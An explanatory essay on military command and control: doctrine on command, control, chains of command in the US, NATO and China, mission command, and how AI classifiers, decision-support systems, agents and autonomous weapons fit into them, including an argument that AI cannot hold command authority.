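# Command and control structures in military decision-making with AI systems

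## Command, control and the AI systems involved

Command and control (C2) is the work of directing military forces towards a mission. It includes the commander who makes decisions, the officers who assist, the procedures they follow, and the headquarters and networks that carry decisions to the troops and reports back to the commander. AI systems now contribute to this work by identifying objects in images, proposing plans, searching intelligence files and, in some weapons, choosing what to strike.

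*ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's basic manual on command and control (C2), defines it as the "exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces given to that commander, in order to accomplish a mission. All the American services share this definition. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* defines C2 as the "process and means" for exercising such authority. Soldiers use the term both for the activity in the American definition and for the apparatus in the Australian one.

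The standard example of the apparatus is the Battle of Britain in 1940, which the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) retells. The German air force had more aircraft and better radars than the British, but the Royal Air Force had a better organisation around its radars. Radar reports went first to a filter room, where staff resolved conflicts between them. Operations staff combined the filtered reports with observers' reports and data on friendly aircraft, and sector controllers then guided fighters to meet the raid. Many people worked in this system, but Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, as head of Fighter Command, was answerable for it.

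### Where command ends and control begins

There is little dispute about what command means. The American and Australian forces both define it as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Command always belongs to a person, not a headquarters, and a commander who delegates some of it remains responsible for the result.

The definition of control is less settled. Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, a book from the Pentagon's C2 research programme, distinguish command from control by function. Command sets the intent and the initial conditions (roles, limits and resources). Control checks whether events are on track and makes adjustments within those limits. In their example of a heated room, command sets the target temperature, and control compares the thermometer reading with the target and turns the heating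 up or down. Once an operation has begun, they count every adjustment as control except a change of intent, which is always command.

An Australian Defence Force manual defines control as a kind of authority. It covers "part of the activities" of subordinate organisations, or of organisations not normally under that commander, together with the responsibility for carrying out orders. Control in this sense is narrower than command. If an engineer company spends two days building bridges where a neighbouring commander wants them, while its discipline and training stay with its own commander, the neighbour controls the company's bridge-building but does not command the company. Armed forces have formal grades of this partial authority, including operational control. The manual also treats control as an activity made up of direction, feedback, information and communication, so even a single armed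 force uses the word in two ways.

The difference begins to matter once software does some of the work. For example, a program might move ammunition trucks between artillery units within limits that a commander has set. Under Alberts and Hayes's functional account, the program is performing control. Under the Australian definition, control is an authority that only a commander can hold, so the program cannot perform it and is part of the means. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, see an advantage in the functional account because it lets an analyst describe a change in who or what performs a function without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

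The drawback of a purely functional account of command and control (C2) is that it doesn't help identify who is accountable when, for example, trucks go to the wrong place. Alberts and Hayes acknowledge that C2 as they treat it concerns what gets done, not who does it, and need not have one individual in charge. A workable vocabulary has to cover both authority and function. Command is then the lawful authority to direct forces, with the responsibility that goes with it, and control is the directing and adjusting of forces so that they carry out decisions made under that authority.

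### One order, from corps to battery

In a hypothetical case, a corps (a formation of several divisions) has to cross a river. Its commander decides that one division will cross at dawn on Thursday and that the enemy guns on the far bank must be silent by then.

The corps staff turn this into a written order. A staff is the group of officers who inform, plan and coordinate on a commander's behalf, with no command authority of their own. Under Australian doctrine, the commander is personally responsible for a few parts of the order, including the mission statement and the commander's intent, which is a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. The staff can draft nearly everything else.

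The division is the next echelon, or level, down in the chain of command. According to the U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), planning normally starts when orders arrive from the echelon above. So the division's commander and staff now work out what the corps order requires of them and issue a narrower order, which gives an artillery battalion a stretch of the far bank and a set of hours. The battalion divides the targets among its batteries, the units that man the guns. The battery receives a location, a type and number of shells, and a time.

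Commanders pass down limits along with the order. Rules of engagement set out when a force may fire and at what targets. Alberts and Hayes class these rules among the constraints that vary with the situation, unlike those that come from culture or human nature. Suppose that here the rules forbid fire within 500 metres of a hospital unless the division commander approves it.

Reports travel in the opposite direction from orders. The battery reports that it has fired, and a drone operator reports that two enemy guns are still active. Orders pass from commander to commander through the command channel, while staffs pass reports on ammunition to other staffs. The corps can then revise its plan through fragmentary orders, which change only part of an existing order. Moving the barrage forward an hour is control in Alberts and Hayes's sense. If the corps commander gives up the crossing and tells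 the division to hold the near bank, that is command, because it changes the intent.

American headquarters staffs all have much the same structure, which ARSOF History's *The General Staff System* describes. Section 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations and training, 4 logistics, 5 civil-military operations and 6 signals. A letter before the number shows the kind of headquarters: S for a brigade or lower, G for a division or above, J for a headquarters of several services, and C for a multinational one. A G-2, for example, is the intelligence section of a division or corps. A chief of staff, or an executive officer in smaller units, supervises all the sections. The scheme follows the commander's duties, which the U.S. Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940) divided into four groups that match today's sections 1 to 4. The Fandom wiki article *Staff (military)* traces the modern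 staff to Louis Alexandre Berthier, who became chief of staff of the French Army of Italy in 1795. Napoleon took over that army a year later and adopted Berthier's system. This is why critics such as Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, use the label "Napoleonic" for a staff model they consider too slow. The connection is rather loose, since Napoleon used the system only in his own command group and the American army has staffs at every echelon.

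### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and air force colonel, gave the best-known account of how commanders make decisions in combat. The commander first observes something, such as drone footage of guns moving on the far bank of a river. The commander then orients by interpreting the observation in light of experience and context; perhaps this enemy moved its guns last week just before an attack. The commander then decides, acts and observes the result, which starts the loop again. Orientation is especially important because it also affects what the commander notices. Boyd argued that the side that completes this loop faster gains an advantage because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already passed.

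Boyd's loop appeals to AI developers. Richard and colleagues note that an AI agent's functions (sensing, deciding, acting and learning) closely parallel those in the loop, which makes it a natural starting point for asking where an agent might fit. NATO has a more detailed version, in which a central function connects collecting, decision-making and effecting.

Both models follow a single decision-maker, so they leave out the boundaries of authority and the dealings and flow of information between echelons. In the river example, software might cut the battalion's loop from twenty minutes to four. If the target is 300 metres from the hospital, the battalion still has to wait for the division commander, who is working through a separate loop with other requests in the queue. Boyd's four steps don't include that wait or specify who may end it. Speeding up the battalion may only lengthen the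 queue. Richard and colleagues therefore turn to the C2 approach space, a model that compares command arrangements by who decides, who talks to whom and who knows what.

### Four kinds of AI system

Research on human-machine teaming offers a way to sort military AI by its effect on a decision. The scheme, which Richard and colleagues cite, divides the work that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Four kinds of system roughly match these stages, though one product can span several.

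A classifier detects and labels objects. Given drone video of the far bank, it draws a box round a shape and labels it a howitzer, with a confidence score. It does not propose any action. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system that merges many sensor feeds into one picture for commanders without predicting or recommending anything. They call such AI purely descriptive. They concede that it still affects what people decide, but so does every other piece of information a commander reads.

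An AI decision-support system gathers or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a human who decides. It might take the howitzers that the classifier found, rank them by their threat to the crossing, and propose which battery should fire at each. Somebody has already framed the question and connected the sources before the human gets an answer.

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, usually with a language model at its core, and it takes over much of that framing. If told to find whatever artillery threatens the crossing, the agent might query the drone feed and the intercepted radio traffic, decide not to wait for a satellite image due at midnight, pass the ammunition calculations to a second agent, and return three options. It may also keep a memory between sessions. Because each step feeds the next, small variations build up, and Richard and colleagues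 warn that two runs with identical inputs can produce substantially different results.

Agent Network is a borderline case between decision support and AI agents. The US Department of War, called the Department of Defense until September 2025, launched it in June 2026, promising "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. These options are decision support, but the use of agents to produce them matters to anyone who has to check them. Testers can list an ordinary decision-support system's sources in advance, whereas an agent chooses its sources while it runs.

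The remaining kind is a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 puts it. Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon. They add that autonomy comes in degrees and that there is no accepted standard for when a weapon is fully autonomous. At the river, a person could choose the search area and launch time for a munition that then circles above the far bank, selects a gun and dives on it.

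It is more useful to distinguish these systems by what happens without further human action than by their software, since the same classifier could serve an analyst's screen or steer a munition. If no human does anything more, a label or recommendation stays on a screen, an agent may keep making new queries and revising its options, and a munition strikes.

### Having authority and shaping the decision

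Authority to decide is a right that a particular person holds by law and rank, but anyone or anything that affects what that person sees, or which choices seem open, also influences the decision. The staff in Dowding's filter room had no authority to send fighters, but the fighters went where the filtered picture showed the raid to be. A mistake in that room could therefore have sent them to the wrong place even if every order came from the person authorized to give it.

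Armed forces have long had habits for containing the influence of staffs. Under Australian doctrine, staff officers should give honest, independent opinions, and commanders should critically appraise what the staff provide. Commanders should also decide personally which information they most need, though the staff may help. An AI agent that picks its own sources takes over part of that task. Richard and colleagues go further and argue that choosing the sources gives the agent decision rights, often without anyone in the organisation having decided that it should. This seems correct as a description of the effect, but it stretches the term if a decision right is a permission, because nobody gave the agent one and the commander can still refuse every option it offers.

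The influence can also run downwards. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose that AI condense field reports as they move up the chain of command and distil guidance as it moves down to the troops. They see the resulting differences in who knows what as a strength. But condensing means leaving things out, and the choice of what to leave out affects both the commander's decision and the troops' understanding of it.

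An article in Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders will become the agents of advanced AI systems, but the difficulty also arises in much more ordinary cases. The agent at the river offered three options, none of which was to wait until midnight for the satellite image. The division commander picked one with full authority, and the log records a lawful decision by the right officer. The log can't show whether the commander would have preferred to wait, because nobody at headquarters knew there was an image to wait for.

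## The chain of command: who may give orders to whom

The division commander at the river had the authority to choose among the agent's options because superiors had delegated it through the chain of command. The chain links superiors to subordinates, who take orders from them and are accountable to them. In the United States, Congress has defined the top of that chain by law.

### Two lines from the President

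American forces answer to the President along two lines, one for operations and one for administration. Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* chapter, the operational line runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, who now also uses the title Secretary of War, and then to the head of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. A combatant command is a headquarters with a broad, lasting mission and forces from more than one service. Seven of the eleven commands cover regions, as Central Command does the Middle East, and four cover functions such as cyber operations.

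The administrative line runs from the President and the Secretary to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Their departments recruit, train and equip forces, then supply them to the combatant commands. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), forces not assigned to a combatant command are only on this line. Assigned forces are on both the administrative and operational lines. For instance, the commander of Naval Forces Central Command takes operational orders from the head of Central Command but answers to the Navy's leadership for discipline, training and routine logistics.

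The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is on neither line. The Chairman advises the President and the Secretary, and the President may send orders to combatant commanders through the Chairman. The Secretary may also ask the Chairman to oversee the commands' activities, but under the statute this "does not confer any command authority". When the Chairman passes an order to a combatant commander, its authority comes from the Secretary or the President.

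Congress created this arrangement in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. After the Second World War, President Truman wanted the services to work together more closely, while others feared that a unified military leadership would threaten civilian control. The compromise was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the service chiefs that could advise but not command. But the chiefs also had executive and administrative duties towards the combatant commands, which let them influence operations they had no authority to direct. Some observers blamed failures such as the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 and the deployment of Marines to Beirut in 1983 on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. The Act put the combatant commanders in charge.

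### Four degrees of authority

A combatant commander can't direct every battalion, so subordinate commanders need authority too. American forces use four standard relationships for this. The definitions in the table come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for the Armed Forces of the United States* (2013), as amended in 2017.

| Relationship | What the holder may do | What it leaves out | Who can hold it |
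|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant command authority (COCOM) | Organise and employ forces, assign tasks, direct operations, joint training and logistics, convene courts-martial | The services' own duty to supply their forces | Combatant commanders only, who cannot delegate or transfer it |
| Operational control (OPCON) | Organise and employ forces, assign tasks, set objectives, direct operations and joint training | Logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation, unit training | Commanders at any echelon of the command, by delegation |
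| Tactical control (TACON) | Direct movements and manoeuvres in detail for a given task | Reorganising the force, changing a subordinate commander's function, administration, supply | Commanders at any echelon of the command, by delegation |
| Support | Set the targets, priorities and timing of another force's help | Choosing the units and methods that provide the help | A commander whom a common superior names as the one to support |

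Combatant commanders can't delegate their combatant command authority, but they can delegate most of its operational content as operational control. A support relationship is between two commanders who have the same superior. The Joint Chiefs call support "somewhat vague but very flexible" and intend it to be so. If the two commanders can't agree on what help is possible, the superior who set up the relationship has to find a solution.

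Suppose rebels are closing in on a capital, and the combatant commander forms a joint task force under an admiral to evacuate the American embassy. The commander attaches an Army infantry battalion to the task force for three weeks. Attachment is for temporary moves, and a permanent or open-ended move would normally require reassignment. The order must state which command relationship the new commander gains and the old one gives up, and in this case the admiral gains operational control. For the day of the evacuation, the admiral gives a Marine colonel tactical control of the battalion and orders a destroyer to support the colonel.

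The colonel can send one of the battalion's companies to hold the airport road and tell it when to pull back. The admiral, but not the colonel, can split the battalion into two groups and mix them with Marines. The admiral can also suspend the battalion's commander from duty, but would normally leave the punishment of a soldier who falls asleep on guard to the Army's own chain of command. The Army also supplies spare parts for the battalion's trucks. The colonel may name a rebel mortar as a target and ask the destroyer to fire at noon, while the ship's captain decides which gun to use and where to sail. Only the Secretary of Defense can order the battalion's transfer to a different combatant commander.

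It is less clear whether the admiral may move the battalion's anti-tank platoon from one company to another. The Joint Chiefs and the U.S. Army's *Command & Support Relationships*, a reference chart, both exclude internal organisation from operational control. But an article published by the Army points out that joint doctrine never defines "internal organization". An admiral who expects to need that power would do well to have it written into the attachment order.

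### Unity of command and span of control

The battalion now has an admiral, a colonel and the Army above it, and their orders could conflict. Unity of command is meant to prevent this by requiring all forces with a common purpose to operate under one commander with the authority to direct them. The Joint Chiefs add a more precise rule that no two commanders may hold the same kind of authority over a force at once. The battalion's command structure follows this rule because the admiral has operational control, the colonel has tactical control and the Army has administrative control. If an Army brigadier also had tactical control, the brigadier could order the company to the embassy while the colonel ordered it to stay on the road, and the company's captain would not know whom to obey.

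Span of control is the number of subordinates one commander directs. Limiting it protects the commander from overload, since every subordinate sends reports and needs decisions. The Joint Chiefs give this as one reason for a joint force commander to create a component command, such as one in charge of all the aircraft.

The fewer subordinates each commander directs, the more echelons a force needs. If no commander directs more than four, a force of 64 companies needs 21 headquarters (16 battalion, four brigade and one at the top), and an order from the top takes three steps to reach a company. If each commander can direct eight, the force needs only nine headquarters and the order takes two steps. Software that sorts reports and drafts routine replies might let commanders direct more subordinates and so remove an echelon, but only if paperwork is what limits them. Commanders also have to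 know their subordinates well enough to judge what they will do under pressure, and software helps less with that.

### NATO: limited authority on loan

Unity of command is harder to achieve in an alliance because governments don't hand over their forces completely. In NATO's terminology, full command covers every aspect of operations and administration and exists only within a nation's own forces. When a country contributes a brigade to a NATO operation, it formally transfers operational command or some lesser authority to the NATO commander from a stated time. The home government keeps the rest and can take the brigade back.

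NATO's terms only partly match the American ones. Operational command, which is not one of the four American relationships, lets a NATO commander assign missions, redeploy units and reassign forces. NATO's operational control (OPCON) is narrower than the American version, because a commander who holds it may direct a unit for specified tasks but may not break it up and employ its parts separately. An American officer who sees "OPCON" in a NATO order could therefore think it grants more authority than it does.

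Governments also attach caveats, which restrict where their troops may go or what they may do. During the war in Afghanistan, for example, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. A government can also step in during an operation. In June 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where Russian troops had arrived first. Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British commander of the NATO force on the ground, refused, and London backed him. Clark was Jackson's superior in the alliance, but Jackson also had a national chain of command.

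The Joint Chiefs accept that unity of command may be impossible in multinational operations. They ask instead for unity of effort, meaning coordination towards a shared objective by forces that may have different commanders. A program that allocated tasks across a coalition would have to treat each country's caveats as limits, and its users would have to know which government could lift each one.

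### China: commander, commissar and committee

In China, authority is shared within the unit. The People's Liberation Army is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. Its highest body is the Central Military Commission, which is both a party organ and a state organ, with the same leadership. The commission's chairman, Xi Jinping, has the final say under what Chinese documents call the chairman responsibility system. Under reforms made in 2016, theatre commands below the commission direct operations while the services build and train forces, a division similar to the one Goldwater-Nichols made in the United States.

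A Chinese brigade has a commander and a political commissar, who are formally equal and both sit on its party committee. The committee decides major questions collectively. The commander is then responsible for carrying out military decisions, and the commissar for political work, which includes personnel matters, indoctrination and party discipline. In an emergency, the leading officers may act first and report to the committee afterwards.

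The American rule on unity of command does not allow this arrangement, even though the Chinese system concentrates more power in one person at the top. The arrangement helps the party because no commander can easily turn a unit against it. It probably slows decisions, since two people have to agree, though the emergency provision reduces the delay. An AI system's recommendation that needs one officer's approval in an American brigade could need approval from two officers, or from a committee, in a Chinese one.

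### Could an AI system hold a place in the chain?

All these systems are designed for people to fill the positions. An AI system might in principle enter the chain as a subordinate that receives orders, a relay that passes them on, or a superior that gives them.

AI systems can receive instructions and act on them. Hepworth and colleagues describe machines shifting from tools to teammates and argue that humans move from controlling robots to commanding them as the robots become more autonomous. But being a subordinate also means having duties under military law. A lieutenant must refuse a plainly unlawful order and may face trial for disobeying a lawful one. If a drone departs from its instructions, it has malfunctioned, and investigators turn to the people who built, tested or launched it.

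It is more accurate to treat such a system as equipment that belongs to a human subordinate, and American plans do so. In September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to become a combatant command by October 2027. A four-star officer would lead it, and the machines would be its equipment. A Senate bill described by the Congressional Research Service would establish a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

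Relaying orders is an easier role for a machine because it requires no authority. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for example, relays orders but has no command authority. However, a relay that rewrites an order can change its meaning. If an AI agent turns a corps order into separate instructions for each division and drops the words "only if the bridge is intact", a division that follows its instructions is obeying an order no commander gave. An AI relay avoids this problem if it passes on the exact text, or if an officer checks the new version and issues it as an order.

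The one apparent precedent for AI as a superior is a flight on 15 December 2020, when the U.S. Air Force flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft with an AI co-pilot called ARTUµ. Konaev's *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here* describes the program as the "mission commander", in control of the sensors and navigation and with final decision authority in the team. This transferred decisions from a person to a program, but only for one aircraft on one flight, and being called mission commander gave the program no rank. If it had made a bad choice, the Air Force would have had to question the people who put it in that role.

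### The argument from accountability

The case against giving a machine command authority can be set out in steps:

1. Authority in a chain of command comes only from the law or from someone who already has it.
2. Whoever receives command authority becomes accountable for its use.
3. Accountability requires someone who can take on duties and answer for breaking them.
4. No AI system can take on duties or answer for breaking them.
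5. So no AI system can receive command authority.

Standard doctrine links authority to accountability. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat both as inherent in command. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (decision-making and leadership). Software can take over some of the decision-making without acquiring responsibility, authority or accountability. American law also assumes that a commander is a person. Under the U.S. Code, the President may appoint only an officer to lead a combatant command, and may waive the requirement of experience in joint posts only for an officer.

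The Joint Chiefs advise commanders to let staff officers make routine decisions within the commander's intent, so people with no command of their own already exercise delegated authority. Software could perhaps do the same tasks, but it can't be held accountable in the same way. A commander can question or punish a staff officer who misuses that authority. When a program sends ammunition trucks to the wrong place, the only people to question are its makers and users.

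The claim that machines can't answer for what they do is more open to dispute. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, the Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that ethical decisions should be reserved to people because computers will not feel regret, will not stand trial for war crimes and cannot explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home dead. But an operator can shut down a faulty program, just as a superior can relieve a bad commander, and legislatures have made companies answerable in court although companies have no feelings.

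Regret is the weakest of these reasons, because armies don't check whether their officers feel it. Being able to stand trial and explain decisions matters more. A court can fine a company and question its directors, but shutting down a program doesn't evidently punish it or establish who decided to rely on it. The argument therefore seems sound for current systems under current law, though a legislature could in principle create a legal status that weakened it.

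### Influence without authority

Machines could direct people in practice even without formal authority over them. The American service chiefs had no command authority before 1986, but they still influenced operations. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect AI to gain much more influence of this kind. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had pictured future units as centaurs, with a human head directing a machine body. In response, Sparrow and Henschke argue that minotaurs are more likely, meaning teams of humans under the control, supervision or command of an AI. Henschke has since said that such systems are more likely to make strategic decisions than individual decisions to kill, with humans "doing the dirty work out in the field".

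An AI system could direct troops without any breach of the chain of command. Suppose a brigade commander orders every patrol to follow the route that a planning program sends to its tablet, unless an officer countermands it. Each route is binding because of the commander's standing order, so authority remains with the commander. But the program determines where the patrols go, and the commander is accountable for perhaps forty routes a night without having read any of them.

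Sparrow imagines someone asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he is there and hearing, "A computer told me to be here." Sparrow expects this answer to do a lot of harm among an occupied population. The legally correct answer would be that the brigade commander ordered it. This identifies who is accountable, but it doesn't explain why the checkpoint is on this street and not the next one.

There is little evidence on whether soldiers would accept such direction. Sparrow and Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied the question among future officers in *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War*. Lushenko summarised one result by saying that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. That would make machine-directed teams a realistic prospect for the next generation of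 officers. But cadets' attitudes are weak evidence of what training could achieve, and weaker evidence of how a platoon would behave when a program sent it somewhere dangerous. Sparrow also cautions against deferring to young people's views, because growing up with a technology can make people less critical of it than they should be.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, mostly aged 36 to 55. The officers imagined a large war against an equally strong enemy, in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine scenarios, in which Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the casualties and the regulation. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers responded,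 producing over 800 observations.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and for protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when humans kept some control than when it was fully autonomous, and more when it was subject to international regulation. Because these features were varied at random, it is reasonable to conclude that they caused the differences, at least among officers like these.

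The experiment bears only indirectly on AI as a superior. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and none of the nine features concerned whether the AI gave the officers orders. Trust may also matter less in an army than elsewhere. Lushenko said in the podcast that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because the military leadership considers those capabilities decisive. If so, members of a unit might follow a program's instructions because an officer had ordered them to, whatever they thought of the program.

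## Mission command: what subordinates decide for themselves

A chain of command defines who may give orders to whom, but not how much those orders should specify. In mission command, superiors state the result they want and why, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In detailed command, superiors also decide the method. According to the US Army's *Mission Command* (2012), commanders have historically used variations of both. AI might change the balance between them, and raises the question of whether the subordinate could be a machine.

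### From Prussia to NATO

Mission command grew out of reforms in the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and could exploit an opening only if they had the authority to decide. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857 to 1888, gave the idea its best-known form. He thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. An article in Small Wars Journal quotes his advice that higher authorities should issue shorter and more general orders. Moltke also objected that generals who keep intervening take over others' work and soon have more than they can do.

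The German name for the method is *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics". Prussia used it against Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in the Defence Horizon Journal, attributes its rise mainly to technology, which had made armies too fast and too spread out for one commander to direct.

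The same article credits *Auftragstaktik* with the German army's tactical superiority in the Second World War. Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider* gives several reasons to doubt this: German commanders used their initiative only within narrow tactical limits, their generals followed Hitler's orders on larger matters, and the army was also large, well armed and politically fanatical. Samuels (2012), in *Understanding Command Approaches*, called the enthusiasm for mission command in military journals since the mid-1980s "unproven". The German army fought well while delegating a lot, but its record doesn't show how much the delegation helped. Ukraine's early successes against a more rigidly commanded Russian army are hard to interpret for the same reason.

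The American army has preferred mission command since the 1980s. British doctrine, which didn't use the term in 1989, now treats it as a central tenet, and Australian doctrine sums it up as "what not how". In 2022 NATO made it the alliance's overarching command philosophy. *Multinational Mission Command* (Sjøgren and Nilsson, 2025) examines that change.

These forces don't all define mission command the same way. NATO's definition combines "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The Defence Horizon Journal article objects that execution is decentralised even in the Russian army, so under this wording a subordinate might have nothing left to decide. The objection seems right. The US Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) avoids the problem by including "subordinate decision making" in its definition. The forces also differ on commander's intent. The American definition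 covers the purpose and the desired end state, while the Australian one adds the method, which leaves less for the subordinate to choose.

### One task, two orders

Suppose the corps from the earlier example is about to cross its river at dawn. During the night, a battalion commander sends a company over by boat to protect the crossing site from enemy reserves. A detailed order might read:

> Cross at the old ferry landing at 2 a.m. Follow the river road north and occupy the crossroads by 4 a.m. Place both anti-tank launchers at the edge of the wood, facing north. Fire only on my order. Withdraw to the landing at 8 a.m., on my order.

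An order by intent might read:

> Our first brigade will cross at dawn and should be across by 8 a.m. Until it is across, keep enemy reserves away from the crossing site. I expect them on the river road. Stay west of the canal, because our artillery will be firing beyond it.

At 3 a.m. the enemy jams the radios. The company's scouts find the river road flooded to the north. They also see enemy vehicles, still west of the canal, approaching on a farm track a kilometre inland.

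Under the detailed order, the captain can occupy the crossroads but can't stop the column from driving past, because the launchers face the wrong way and nobody can give permission to fire. The captain could disobey, but doesn't know whether the battalion has already assigned the track to another unit or to the artillery. The order to withdraw can't reach the captain at 8 a.m., whatever has happened to the brigade.

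The order by intent lets the captain move the launchers to the track and open fire. If the brigade is late, the company stays. The risk is that the battalion commander still believes the company is at the crossroads and may send another unit past it in the dark.

Detailed command suits some operations better than others. The US Army lists river crossings among those that may need centralised control, because many units must act together quickly. A pursuit leaves much more room for initiative. A corps might therefore schedule its boats and bridges to the minute while giving the company on the far bank an intent. American doctrine also expects subordinates in a tightly controlled operation to use initiative when their orders no longer make sense. A captain with a detailed order would then be entitled to improvise, but would have to guess the order's purpose.

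### What mission command depends on

The American manual names seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Hepworth and colleagues compared the principles of NATO and five national armies. Trust, shared understanding and commander's intent each appear on five of the six lists, and no principle appears on all of them.

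The battalion commander needs to trust that the captain is competent, and the captain needs to trust that the commander will stand by a sensible decision that turns out badly. Building this trust usually takes shared experience, so a company that joined the battalion last week is at a disadvantage. Common doctrine and training can provide a basic level of trust in the meantime.

Letters between two Union generals in the American Civil War illustrate shared understanding. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he wanted Joseph Johnston's Confederate army broken up, and would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". He also asked to see Sherman's plan. Sherman replied six days later with a specific plan. He added that Johnston must be kept too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks, which Grant's letter had not spelled out. The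 reply let Grant check, before the campaign began, that Sherman understood its purpose.

The intent has to be short. Under the American manual, soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it even without the written order. Initiative is "disciplined" when it stays within this intent, so the captain shouldn't cross the canal for a tempting target. The commander also accepts the risk that a captain who is free to choose will choose badly. John Boyd, who devised the observe-orient-decide-act loop, described the German version as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in how to do so.

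### Doctrine and practice

Armies appear to profess mission command more than they practise it. Sjøgren and Nilsson interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders and found that NATO commanders lack some of the means that researchers think effective for establishing it within a national army. Education is probably one of these. In *Entering the war machine*, a study of a NATO headquarters, Sjøgren (2025) notes that member states educate their own officers, so a NATO commander can't assume that the staff understand doctrine in the same way. In *Mission Command*, Ochs (2020) also found that national differences in understanding can negatively affect how tactical leaders behave in multinational units. The headquarters Sjøgren studied focused more on processing, or "feeding the beast", than on creative thinking.

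The problem exists within single armies too. *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context* (Nilsson, 2021) surveyed Swedish Army officers and described the practice as "far from straightforward". The US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* quotes General Stephen Townsend, then head of the army's training and doctrine command, as saying that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Part of the confusion was over the term "mission command", which the army used from 2012 for a philosophy, a group of staff tasks and a system of equipment. In 2019 it brought back "command and control" for the general activity.

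These interviews and surveys record officers' opinions, and none of the studies counts how often superiors overrule subordinates on how to carry out a task. But senior officers have little reason to invent a failure in their own organisations, so their agreement is some evidence that the failure is real. Sjøgren and Nilsson propose modest remedies: commanders should use simple language, arrange training in prudent risk-taking, and make sure that officers read and discuss the doctrine.

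### Will AI move decisions up or down?

The Prussian reformers delegated decisions partly because the officer on the spot knew more. AI could remove that advantage. If software merges drone video, satellite images and radio reports into a single picture, the division commander may see the column on the farm track before the captain does. The commander would then naturally want to call the captain and say where to put the launchers. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that an apparently "omniscient operational picture" may tempt senior leaders to micromanage. The worry predates current AI, and the article quotes a 1996 prediction that mission command would end with the last non-digital company command. It also cites the French Army's finding that centralising digital tools can discourage or even paralyse subordinate initiative.

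Moltke's practical objection still applies, because even a division commander with a perfect picture of the battlefield has dozens of companies to think about. Software could draft instructions for every company, but the commander would approve most of them without much thought, and the result would be detailed command in which software determined the details.

AI could also have the opposite effect. If it runs on a front-line company's own equipment, it keeps working when the enemy jams the network. It might identify the vehicles on the track and work out which positions the launchers could hit them from, which a captain would once have needed a battalion staff to do.

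Matei and Reed make this case in detail. They propose a first step, "condensation", that turns raw material into structured data. Computer vision labels roads and buildings in drone footage, one kind of database records links between people, places and events, and another connects reports with similar meanings. "Distillation" then extracts what a particular commander needs. A headquarters might choose three to five critical questions, such as whether a bridge is still usable. Simple rules would raise an alert when the answer changed, and teams of people and machines would handle harder questions, such as whether the enemy is preparing to attack. Instead of forty reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would receive one message with a warning that the main supply route is blocked and a recommended alternative.

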